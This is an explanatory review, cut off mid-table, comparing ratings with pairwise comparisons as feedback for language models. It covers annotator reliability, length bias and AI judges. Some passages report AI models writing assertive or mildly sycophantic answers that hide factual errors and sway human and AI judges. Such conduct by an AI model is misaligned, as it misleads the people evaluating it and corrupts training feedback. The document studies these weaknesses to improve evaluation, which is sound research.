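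Ratings and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Random matching would give about 56%. The closest thing to a baseline is a check in which the researchers compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, and these agreed 62.7% of the time under the same scoring. So switching formats produced about as much disagreement as switching people within one format. The format may still have had an effect, because one person's vote is noisier than a panel's, so two panels using the same format would probably have agreed more than 62.7% of the time.

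Bansal and colleagues redrew the panels of three and found that the disagreement rate varied little, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. This suggests that the 60% figure is stable, but it doesn't explain the disagreement. When they used GPT-4 as the judge, the rate fell to 50%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Both models are old by now, and stronger judges might disagree with themselves less.

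Ratings and comparisons favored opposite answers mostly when the two ratings were close. In these reversals, GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings differed by an average of only 1.12 points. Since it rated in whole numbers, at least 88% of its reversed pairs must have been one point apart. People's ratings differed by an average of 1.28 points on reversed pairs and 1.58 points on pairs where the formats agreed. In one example where the formats agreed, one answer to a simple factual question was right and the other was wrong, and the ratings were far apart. A persuasive error is harder to spot, so an answer containing one may well be rated close to a correct answer.

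### Evidence that the formats differ systematically

The researchers also collected ratings in a third way, by showing two answers side by side and asking for a score from 1 to 7 for each. These scores implied a different verdict from the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, even though both used the same scale. Seeing the other answer may change the scores, but noise could again explain much of the difference. Comparing the side-by-side scores with the direct choices would be a more useful test, but the paper does not report that comparison.

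In a second experiment, the researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca generated 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. This method, called best-of-64, leaves the policy unchanged. People then compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. The table gives the gain in win rate, in percentage points, over a randomly chosen Alpaca answer.

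| How people judged the answers | Picked by the rating-trained model | Picked by the comparison-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Ratings | +5.0 | +4.3 |

The researchers conclude that each format favors models selected with that format. For human judges, the evidence is convincing only for comparisons. With 553 instructions, each win rate has a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so the 0.7-point advantage in the bottom row could easily be chance. The comparison-trained model may simply have been better, and the ratings too coarse to show the difference.

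The pattern is clearer with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. When the researchers used a different network, RoBERTa-Large, for the reward models, the rating-trained one won by 47.7% to 42.0% when the judge rated answers and lost by 43.9% to 47.3% when it compared them. Random noise wouldn't produce that reversal. The pattern also held when the researchers converted the ratings to comparisons and trained both reward models with the same loss, so the difference seems to come from the judgments themselves. But GPT-3.5-Turbo had also supplied the training feedback, and a reward model trained on a judge's tendencies in one format should do well when the same judge uses that format again.

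The researchers also fine-tuned Alpaca on the selected answers, which changed the policy itself. The same-format advantage shrank to 1.0 point under ratings and 1.3 under comparisons, too little to mean much. None of these evaluations checked answers against known facts. Given these results, developers would still do well to evaluate a model in more than one format before deciding that one kind of feedback trained it better.

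### Seeing one answer or two

Rating and comparing differ in the kind of response the annotator gives and in how many answers the annotator sees at once. Psychologists have studied these two differences separately. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews experiments in which people's preferences changed depending on whether they saw the options together or one at a time.

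*The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) reports an experiment that asked students what salary they would offer a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in an unfamiliar computer language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered more to the experienced one ($33,200 against $31,200). Those who saw only one offered more to the candidate with high grades ($32,700 against $26,800). Everyone answered in dollars, so the reversal must have come from whether students saw one candidate or both.

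The proposed explanation is that some qualities are easy to judge alone and others are hard to judge without a comparison. The students knew that 4.9 was an excellent average, but they had little idea whether 10 programs was a lot until they saw it next to 70.

If this is right, giving people a sense of the scale should remove the reversal, and in another experiment it did. Participants priced two CD players, one with better sound and one that held more discs. The researchers described sound quality with a distortion figure that meant little to most people. When participants judged one player at a time, they offered more for the one that held more discs ($256 against $212), but when they saw both, they offered more for the one with better sound ($228 against $204). Once the researchers told them the best and worst distortion figures on the market, they preferred the better-sounding player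 whether they saw one or both. This suggests that a rating guide should include examples of very good and very bad answers, so that annotators who see one answer at a time still have something to compare it with.

One example from Bansal and colleagues fits the explanation. The instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that used two names once each. The first answer partly followed the rules, while the second told a little story and broke most of them. People who rated the answers separately checked them against the rules and gave the first a 4 and the second a 2. Two of the three people who compared them chose the second, and one explained that the first was "kind of boring in comparison". People can easily spot a broken rule in a single answer, but they may see how lively an answer is more clearly when they compare it with a dull one.

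Another example suggests the opposite. Separate raters gave two answers a 6 and a 7, but two of the three people who compared them preferred the answer rated 6 because they thought the other broke a rule. The paper's abstract also says that people reward dense answers when rating and accuracy when comparing, which is roughly the opposite of what happened in the fill-in-the-blank example. So the study doesn't firmly show that either format makes people care more about accuracy.

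The psychology doesn't settle this either. An annotator who saw both answers to the question about moons would at least see that they conflict. But everyone in the hiring experiment knew that more programming experience was better, whereas many annotators won't know which planet is the better answer. Anyone can see, though, that B gives a reason and A doesn't.

Annotators might also penalize an obvious error in a long, informative answer less when they compare it with another answer than when they rate it alone. In an analogous case, Hsee (1998) found that people valued a dinnerware set of 24 intact pieces more than one with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones when they judged the sets separately, but less when they saw them together. Undervaluing the larger set is a mistake, because its owner can throw away the broken pieces. A reader can't as easily discard a false claim in medical advice,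 so the harsher separate judgment might be better there.

### Choosing and scoring use different weights

People may weigh the qualities of the same options differently depending on how they are asked to respond. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic compared choice with matching, a task in which people fill in a missing value to make two options equally attractive. The most important quality counts for more when people choose than when they match.

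To see how this can reverse a preference, suppose an annotator thinks that one answer deserves 6 for accuracy and 3 for clarity, and another 4 for accuracy and 6 for clarity. If accuracy gets 70% of the weight when the annotator chooses, the first answer wins by 5.1 to 4.6. If it gets half the weight when the annotator scores, the second wins by 5.0 to 4.5. The annotator's opinion of each quality hasn't changed. (The numbers are invented.)

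Annotators don't normally use matching, but Fischer and Hawkins tested other tasks in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*. When people said how strongly they preferred an option, they favored the one better on the most important quality about as much as they did when choosing. When they put a monetary value on each option, they behaved more as they did in matching, and ratings fell in between.

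When annotators care most about accuracy, this is a modest argument for comparisons over ratings and a reason for caution about the prices that Whitfill and Slocum collected. The same effect would work against accuracy if annotators care most about how pleasant an answer is to read.

### Preferences made up on the spot

These explanations assume that annotators have some view of the answers before giving a verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators often don't. They draw on Converse's 1964 survey finding that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. People can also form a judgment while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind, which is called a constructed preference. Experiments on choice blindness, in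 which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice, also cast doubt on how settled preferences are.

If annotators construct a preference this way, the question helps create their opinion, so neither format necessarily distorts a truer one. There may then be nothing to correct on matters of taste, but factual questions still have right answers, and a developer can ask which format leads annotators to check the facts.

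Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgments in two datasets of ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, people rated chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful prompts were. When one person rated the same or similar material more than once, the researchers counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent.

In PRISM, one annotator rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated an accurate explanation of a treasure-hunting game's rules 89 and then 15. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical prompt and answer from the same model at least 15 points apart. In their interpretation, 25 were non-attitudes, 14 were constructed preferences, 4 were errors such as not reading the answer, and 1 was a real but unsettled view. They chose these cases for their large gaps, so the sample can't be used to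 estimate how common such gaps are. For similar PRISM material, the paper's estimates are 19.9% of pairs in the main analysis and 54.9% in a robustness check.

PluriHarms has a headline inconsistency rate of 36% (240 of 673 pairs). This overstates unreliability because some of the paired prompts really did differ in how harmful they were. The researchers' own classification implies that about 106 of the 240 gaps were in the direction they expected. The three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words are a fairer test. On these, 71% of the paired ratings differed by no more than 15 points, but 17% differed by more than 30. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version 0.

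The less consistent annotators also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is not random noise that averages out. But for this analysis they measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on the same theme, relative to that person's ratings in general. On this measure, someone who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones would look inconsistent, and someone who rates everything on a theme near 100 would look both consistent and strict.

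All of these judgments are ratings, so they can't show whether comparisons are more stable, but they do show that one person's score can change a lot even when the format stays the same. That makes the missing baseline in Bansal and colleagues' study more important. Collecting one is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 project. If the same people rated and compared the answers, and repeated some items in each format, a developer could see how much disagreement between ratings and comparisons remains after accounting for people's ordinary inconsistency.

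## Which format do people use most reliably, and does it track quality?

People usually agree more when they compare two things than when they score each one, and they often work faster. Checking whether their comparisons are also more accurate is harder, because it requires knowing which answer is better.

### Why comparing is often easier

One advantage of comparisons is that they avoid differences in how people use rating scales. Suppose Ana only gives scores from 4 to 6 and Ben only gives scores from 7 to 9, but both think answer A is better than answer B. If both score both answers, Ana might give A a 6 and B a 4, Ben might give A a 9 and B a 7, and A would win by an average of 7.5 to 5.5. But if Ana scores only A and Ben scores only B, A can get a 6 and B a 7, so B wins. If Ana and Ben had compared the two answers instead, both would have chosen A. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018)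 studies this problem for reviewers who each score a different item.

Random error matters even when everyone uses the scale in the same way. Suppose answer A is 1 point better than answer B, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The gap between the two scores includes both errors, so it has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, and one person will score A higher only 68% of the time. Someone who compares the answers directly makes only one judgment, and if the error in that judgment has a standard deviation of 1 point, they will choose A 84% of the time.

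Anyone can turn two scores into a comparison, but *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that this makes scores at least as informative as comparisons only if people make the same errors in both formats. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested that assumption in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each experiment had 100 participants, randomly assigned either to give a number for every item or to choose the item with the larger number from each pair. The researchers then converted the numbers to comparisons and counted the errors.

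| Task | Errors: comparing | Errors: scoring | Median time: comparing | Median time: scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photos | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
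| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing was faster and produced fewer errors in every task. The last two tasks have no right answers, so "errors" there means disagreements between participants. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare things by first scoring each one in their heads. For example, someone may know which of two cities is farther away without being able to estimate either distance in miles.

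The results are less reassuring for the spelling task, the only one where participants had to find errors in a text. Their comparisons were wrong 40% of the time, not much better than chance. None of the tasks paired a wrong answer with an appealing explanation.

### When averaged scores carry more information

The winner's share of the votes indicates the size of a gap only while some people still vote the other way. In the example above, where direct comparisons have an error of 1 point, a gap of 4 points and a gap of 6 would both produce nearly unanimous votes. Averaged scores could still distinguish the two gaps, because with 25 people the error in each average would be only 0.3 points.

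Shah and colleagues worked out how these advantages trade off. Suppose people make $n$ judgments, spread evenly over $d$ items, and each score has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. The expected squared error in an item's estimated quality is then

$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

which is the usual formula for the error of an average. For comparisons with error $\sigma_o$, the researchers prove that the best achievable error is some multiple of $d\sigma_o^2/n$. The multiple can grow when the gaps between items are large relative to the noise, because votes then become nearly unanimous. But it doesn't depend on $n$ or $d$, so collecting more judgments will not change which format is better. Comparisons win if their noise is low enough.

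A developer can't use the theorem to work out how low that is, because its upper and lower limits for the multiple differ by a factor of at least 400,000. The researchers advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers. When they did this with five workers per format, comparisons had about half the squared error of scores for city distances (0.168 against 0.330). For spelling mistakes, scores had a negligibly lower error than comparisons (0.350 against 0.358). Comparisons gave a more accurate ranking in all three tasks tested.

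Education researchers have long graded essays and other work by comparing pieces with each other, a method called comparative judgment. A statistical model like Bradley-Terry turns the choices into a score for each piece. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) analyzed 101 datasets from several fields and found that ten comparisons per item are generally enough for a reliable scale. AI developers usually collect far fewer, often a single vote on a pair of answers, so the high reliability reported for comparative judgment may not hold for a typical preference dataset.

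### Lawyers judging AI-written legal work

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the formats on the kind of long, specialized answers that AI models now write. Fifty-one practicing lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged answers to 30 tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company. The tasks included rewriting a contract clause in a client's favor and preparing questions for a first client interview.

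Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers at three levels of quality. The researchers told it to make each answer "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects: depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. A judgment counted as correct if it favored the answer written to the higher level. The researchers did not check whether the legal claims in the answers were true, and they trained no model on the results.

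Each lawyer alternated between two formats, comparing every pair of the three answers on one task and scoring each answer with a rubric on the next. Each rubric, written by legal experts for that task, gave points for required elements and deducted points for faults such as invented material.

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-level answer came first | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation after pooling judgments | 0.908 | 0.150 |
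| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlations look much further apart than the percentages because they measure the lawyers' judgment as a group. For each task, the researchers pooled all the lawyers' judgments, used them to rank the three quality levels, and compared this ranking with the intended one. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and −1 a complete reversal. With only three levels, swapping two neighbors lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

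Pooling makes a modest advantage much larger. There were 17 comparisons on average for each pair of levels in a task. If 17 people vote independently and each has a 66.9% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 93% of the time, compared with 64% if each has a 54.2% chance. The actual results were similar. Pooled comparisons put neighboring levels in the right order 88% of the time, and pooled rubric scores did so 57% of the time.

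The 0.908 figure is the relevant one for ranking a few AI models using many experts. For a preference dataset with one vote per pair, 66.9% is more informative, and it means that about a third of the labels are wrong.

### Were the rubrics or the quality levels at fault?

Adding more lawyers might not have made the rubric scores track the intended quality better, because averaging brings scores closer to whatever a rubric measures, which may not be that quality. On about three-quarters of the criteria, answers from different levels got the same number of points. The scores barely tracked the intended quality, but they were not just noise, since two lawyers scoring the same answer agreed moderately (0.442, where 1 is perfect).

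The study can't show whether the weakness lies in rubrics in general or only in these ones. Harvey's experts wrote them to assess legal work, without knowing how the researchers would later vary the answers. In a sample of five rubrics, most criteria matched one of the six intended qualities, mostly completeness. Rubrics that also included criteria for nuance or reasoning might have done better.

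The intended levels could also be wrong. The researchers repeated the experiment with eight AI judges, and all recovered the levels better with comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, favored the higher-level answer 89.0% of the time when comparing and 46.5% when using the rubrics. But one judge, GPT-5.4, deducted an average of 3.0 points from the "excellent" answers and only 1.9 from the "intermediate" ones. If the "excellent" answers did contain more invented or irrelevant material, some of the rubrics' apparent mistakes were reasonable.

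### How much of the advantage was length?

The higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a lawyer who always picked the longer answer would have been more accurate than every human and AI judge in the study.

To see how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. They left the "excellent" answer unchanged and had Claude lengthen the weaker one until it was longer than the "excellent" answer by the same amount it had been shorter. For instance, if the "excellent" answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,200, the weaker one would grow to about 2,800. The lawyers' preference for the "excellent" answer fell from 70.3% of choices to 43.7%, so they now chose the weaker answer more often.

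The researchers then split the original advantage into a part associated with length, $L$, and a remainder, $Q$. They assumed that being longer had helped the "excellent" answer exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it, and that nothing else had changed:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad\qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

This gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$, so length accounts for about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage over chance, with a margin of error from 44% to 94%.

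Some of that preference for longer answers may be justified. A longer legal answer may cover an exception that the shorter one leaves out, and then a lawyer is right to prefer it. Rewriting the weaker answer at more than twice its length may also have improved it, in which case the lawyers were responding to better content.

But some of it probably is bias. If the lawyers were rewarding extra substance, bigger differences in length should have produced clearer preferences. But the higher-level answer won 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and only 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. Perhaps the lawyers just noticed which answer was longer. They made all three comparisons for a task in about six minutes, although the three answers ran to roughly 4,500 words in total, judging from the typical gaps in length. Few people can read that fast, and Yang and colleagues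 acknowledge that part of the time saved may reflect shortcuts such as favoring the longer answer.

Lawyers with at least 20 years of experience chose the higher-level answer in 55.7% of comparisons, less often than any other group. They may have been less impressed by length, or had a different idea of good work.

Researchers could separate bias from substance by lengthening answers with repetition that adds nothing useful, but they would need to test both formats. The lawyers did not use rubrics on the reversed pairs, so the experiment can't show whether rubrics are less sensitive to length. If the split above is right, comparisons would favor the "excellent" answer 57.0% of the time when neither answer had a length advantage. That is close to the rubrics' 54.2%, although length may have raised the rubrics' figure too.

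### Paintings and captions

Studies of images avoid the problem of long answers, and they also find that people agree more when comparing. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings of three kinds, with five experts for each kind, on qualities such as composition and brush technique. The same experts rated the paintings from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs, so differences between the formats were not due to using different people.

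The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they were based on comparisons than on ratings. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made about 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, which by itself would make their rankings from comparisons more stable, but the researchers report that the advantage remained when they used equal numbers. Comparisons also better separated paintings that the experts had sorted into high, medium and low quality after a discussion (92% against 86%). This result is closer to a test of validity, though the standard is still expert opinion.

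Ratings were useful for placing different kinds of paintings on one scale. The experts compared landscapes only with other landscapes, so their choices couldn't show whether the best landscape was better than the best figure painting. Zhao, Lin and colleagues took paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on, used them as fixed points on the 1-to-5 scale, and ordered the other paintings by comparisons. An AI developer could do the same with a small set of carefully rated answers, which would provide the absolute standard that comparisons alone lack.

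In a smaller study, individual ratings varied from person to person, but their averages tracked the reference scores closely. For *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate how well ten captions described their images. Two people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.654, while the group's mean ratings had a correlation of 0.931 with the reference scores. One caption got ratings of 2, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 5 and 5. The mean was 2.4, fairly close to the reference score of 2.75, even though nobody had rated it 3.

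The same people agreed more when they compared captions. Cohen's kappa was 0.85 for captions of different images and 0.78 for captions of the same image, against 0.69 for comparisons derived from their ratings. But many pairs were easy to judge. In the set with the highest agreement, the captions differed by an average of 2.57 points on a five-point scale. The reference scores were averages of other people's ratings, so a high correlation shows that two groups agreed but doesn't show that either was right.

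The researchers also trained models to predict caption quality, and those trained on comparisons did almost as well as those trained on ratings. But the researchers derived the comparisons from existing ratings, so they didn't test whether people's own comparisons make better training data.

Comparing captions saved hardly any time (about 9.5 seconds against 10.2), since people had to read two captions instead of one. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger saving in a five-person study of paintings, where a comparison took 10.7 seconds and a rating took 27.3. Comparisons probably save the most time when the items are quick to look at and choosing a number is hard. They probably save little when annotators have to check long answers for factual errors, unless the annotators skip the checking.

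### When experts disagree on principle

Averaging ratings makes sense if the raters are trying to measure the same thing and make different mistakes. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, describe a case that didn't meet this condition. Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI-written replies to invented messages about mental health, scoring each from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. They had detailed definitions for every score and had practiced together for 90 minutes.

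The raters' agreement was poor on all eight criteria. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor. Disagreement was among the highest on replies about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes could do the most damage.

The lowest figure was for the boundaries criterion, which measured how clearly a reply conveyed the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 92% of the replies a 2. When Expert A gave a reply a 4, Expert C gave it a 2 in 96% of cases, and averaging those scores would produce a 3 that neither expert thought was right. Interviews showed that Expert C gave high scores only to replies that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional, while Expert A was satisfied if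 a reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

The study included no comparisons, but they would probably solve only part of this problem. They remove differences in strictness, since a strict rater and a lenient one can choose the same answer, but not differences in priorities. Suppose one reply is warm and encourages the user to call a crisis line, while another is colder but states that it comes from an AI. Expert B, who cared most about whether a reply would lead someone to seek help, might choose the first, and Expert C the second. A majority vote would record which reply won but not why the experts disagreed. The usual reliability statistic for comparative judgment might not reveal the problem either, since it can be too high when raters have different standards in mind, according to *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment*.

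Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion would help, because at least one expert would have to give up a defensible view. They suggest asking experts to state their approach in advance and keeping the ratings from different approaches separate. A more specific rubric might also help with the boundaries criterion. The psychiatrists could record separately whether a reply says it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help, and they would probably agree on both. They would still disagree about how much each should count, but the developer would know what the disagreement was about.

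With only three psychiatrists, the study can't show how common such conflicts are. Each also rated every reply only once, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency.

### What agreement reveals about correctness

On a factual question, low agreement between annotators rules out high average accuracy, but high agreement doesn't guarantee it. When two annotators choose between a right answer and a wrong one, exactly one of them is right if they disagree, and both are right or both are wrong if they agree. If they agree 73% of the time, as Ouyang and colleagues' annotators did, their average accuracy on such questions could be anywhere from 13.5% to 86.5%. At 95% agreement, the range would be 2.5% to 97.5%.

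To narrow the range, we need to know whether annotators make their mistakes independently. If they do, and each is equally accurate and right more often than wrong, then 73% agreement implies an accuracy of about 84%. But a preference for longer answers could lead many annotators to the same mistake, and working conditions might too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful annotation work may gradually shift what people prefer, possibly in the same direction for everyone on a project. They have no data on this yet, but if they are right, averaging more votes would not remove the bias.

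Developers could detect such a bias by checking some judgments against known answers, but only if the wrong answers are as tempting as those a trained model might produce. Annotators who easily reject "Pluto" as the planet with the most moons might still choose a confidently explained "Jupiter" over the correct answer, "Saturn". If developers test each format with tempting wrong answers, they can count how often annotators choose them, which measures of agreement cannot show.

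## Which format is most easily swayed by confident, long or flattering answers?

A more confident or flattering tone changes AI judges' comparisons far more often than it changes their scores. People also miss errors in confident answers, but researchers don't seem to have tested whether people miss more errors when comparing answers or when rating them.

### Confident answers hide errors from people

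Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors annotators find. They had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They gave the models a hidden instruction to sound authoritative, sound unsure, use complex language or use simple language, and collected a fifth set of answers without one. Annotators marked whether each answer contained any of seven kinds of error, with instructions to check for factual errors using Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

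| Instruction to the model | Answers with a factual error, according to annotators | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers had the most factual errors, but annotators reported the fewest in them, about one for every eleven that the researchers found. In the unsure answers, they reported more than one for every two. Annotators also missed more misrepresentations of the prompt in authoritative answers (they reported 2.6%, compared with the researchers' 19.3%). Complex language had little effect on how many factual errors they reported.

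The researchers' own figures are rough because each tone had at most about 60 checked answers, so 24.6% is only about 14 answers. The researchers were also not neutral judges of their own hypothesis. But the annotators' figures come from a much larger sample, and they fall steadily as the tone becomes more confident. That fall would be justified only if the answers had become more accurate, and nothing suggests that they did.

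Overall ratings have a similar problem. When other annotators rated answers from 1 to 5, factual errors lowered the rating much less than refusals did. Ratings of quality and assertiveness were strongly correlated (0.68), although better answers may simply seem more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, since the models also differed in other ways.

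The study shows that a confident tone can distort ratings and error reports, but not whether it would distort a choice between two answers more or less, because the annotators saw the answers side by side but judged each one separately. Comparisons may have biases of their own, since the lawyers in JudgmentBench preferred longer answers.

### Why confidence passes for accuracy

People tend to see confident speakers as more knowledgeable and credible, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) suggests that this heuristic helps explain why AI-written arguments, which hedged less than human ones, were more persuasive. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) finds that people also rely too much on overconfident models in languages other than English.

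Trusting confident answers often works well with people. Someone who knows the answer usually sounds surer than someone who is guessing, and people who are often confidently wrong lose credibility. But a single line of instructions can make a language model sound like an expert on a subject it often gets wrong.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators were worse at recognizing errors in more fluent and plausible answers. Evaluators notice tone and fluency immediately, but checking a fact may take several minutes, and annotators paid per answer have a reason to hurry.

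Annotators' general impression of an answer may also affect their other judgments of it. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators an answer that belonged to a different prompt. The annotators rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though the guidelines told them to judge facts regardless of the request. If a bad impression makes an answer seem less factual, a good one could make it seem more so.

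### How tone affects AI judges

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) compared the two formats in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, using four open language models as judges, a small and a large one from each of the Llama and Qwen families. Each judge compared pairs of answers, with ties allowed, and scored each answer alone from 1 to 7. The judges saw every pair in both orders so that position would not decide the result.

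The researchers rewrote answers to add a distractor feature, an appealing property that is irrelevant to the criterion. The rewrites were assertive, prolix (wordy and complex) or sycophantic. For example, one original answer to a word problem gave 15 as the number of people who got on a bus, when the correct number is 38. The assertive version read, "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus at the terminal." The sycophantic version added thanks to the user for an interesting problem and kept the same wrong number. This sycophancy is mild because it flatters the user without endorsing a false belief of the user's.

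In the fixed-quality test, both answers were supposed to be equally good. Each prompt had three formatting rules that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The researchers rewrote an answer that followed all three rules in each style. They told the judges to consider only the rules, so the right verdict was a tie. The judges gave both versions the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but when they compared the two, they called a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases and tended to favor the rewritten version.

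A second fixed-quality test used chatbot answers to open-ended questions from MT-Bench. A judge first chose between two answers. The researchers then rewrote the losing answer, keeping its content the same, and asked the judge again. The table shows how often the preference flipped, averaged over the four judges.

| Style of the rewritten answer | Flips when comparing | Flips when scoring |
|---|---|---|
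| Assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Prolix | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Sycophantic | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Confidence, wordiness and flattery were about equally effective, and the large judges were no more resistant than the small ones. But a flip isn't always a mistake, since most MT-Bench questions have no right answer and the rewrites may have made some answers clearer. OpenAI's o3-mini, which wrote them, was more capable than the models that wrote the originals. The researchers didn't include a neutral rewrite, which would have shown how many flips came from rewording alone. Still, the judges saw the same rewrites in both formats, so the rewording alone doesn't explain why they flipped four times as often when comparing answers.

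The variable-quality test had a correct verdict because the two large judges saw one answer that followed all the formatting rules and another that broke one, two or three of them. The judges generally identified the better answer in both formats. When the researchers made the rule-breaking answer more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two rules, while scores stayed about as accurate as before.

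The researchers also tested whether a more assertive tone could raise a model's rank. They ranked the six chatbots in MT-Bench using each format, made the answers of the three lowest-ranked ones more assertive, and ranked all six again. Those three rose considerably in the comparison-based ranking and less in the score-based one.

### Are scores robust or just insensitive?

The scores in the fixed-quality test may have been stable partly because they were coarse. Suppose a judge's impression of an answer is 5.1, and a more confident tone raises it to 5.4. Rounded to whole numbers, both scores are 5, but a comparison would favor the confident version. Rounding would also hide a real improvement of the same size. In the extreme case, a judge that gave every answer a 5 would never be swayed by tone, but its scores couldn't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

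Two details in Tripathi and colleagues' paper support this suspicion. First, in one of its examples of equally good answers, the prompt forbids the word "no", but the assertive version uses it twice. A careful judge should have scored that version lower, so a tie would have been a mistake. Second, when the six models in the leaderboard test were ranked by score, GPT-4 was in the bottom three even though it was probably the best, so the ranking may be stable but isn't very informative.

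Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in AI judges of speech in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*. They made copies of recordings that differed only in volume. All five judges that could compare clips preferred the louder copy, choosing it 58% of the time on average, with ties counted as half. When scoring clips individually, one of these judges gave both copies identical scores, and most of the others showed no clear preference. The judges may still have had a preference for loudness that their scores didn't show. Fifteen human listeners also preferred the louder copy when comparing (61%), but they did not score clips individually.

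The variable-quality test partly answers this objection. If the scores had been too coarse to be useful, they would have tied there too, but they separated good answers from bad. Coarseness also can't explain why the comparisons went wrong. A judge that gave tone and formatting the same weight in both formats would choose the assertive answer only when the gain from tone was larger than the loss from the broken rule. But the loss was large enough to show up in the scores, and the comparisons still often favored the assertive answer. This suggests that the judges gave more weight to tone when they saw the answers together.

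The reply is only partial because the criterion was formatting. A judge can count paragraphs without knowing the subject, but it must know about moons to tell that "Jupiter" is wrong. If it doesn't, scoring each answer separately may not help. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges that work with images as well as text, and 12 became more willing to accept an answer when it came with a plausible explanation.

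### What comparisons gain in return

Comparisons can also reveal small differences in quality that scores miss. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on two sets of answers that people had already judged. One set, MT-Bench, contains ordinary chatbot answers. The other, LLMBar-Adversarial, contains 319 pairs in which the worse answer looks polished but fails to follow the instructions. The table shows how often the judges agreed with people.

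| Judge | Ordinary pairs: comparing | Ordinary pairs: scoring | Deceptive pairs: comparing | Deceptive pairs: scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
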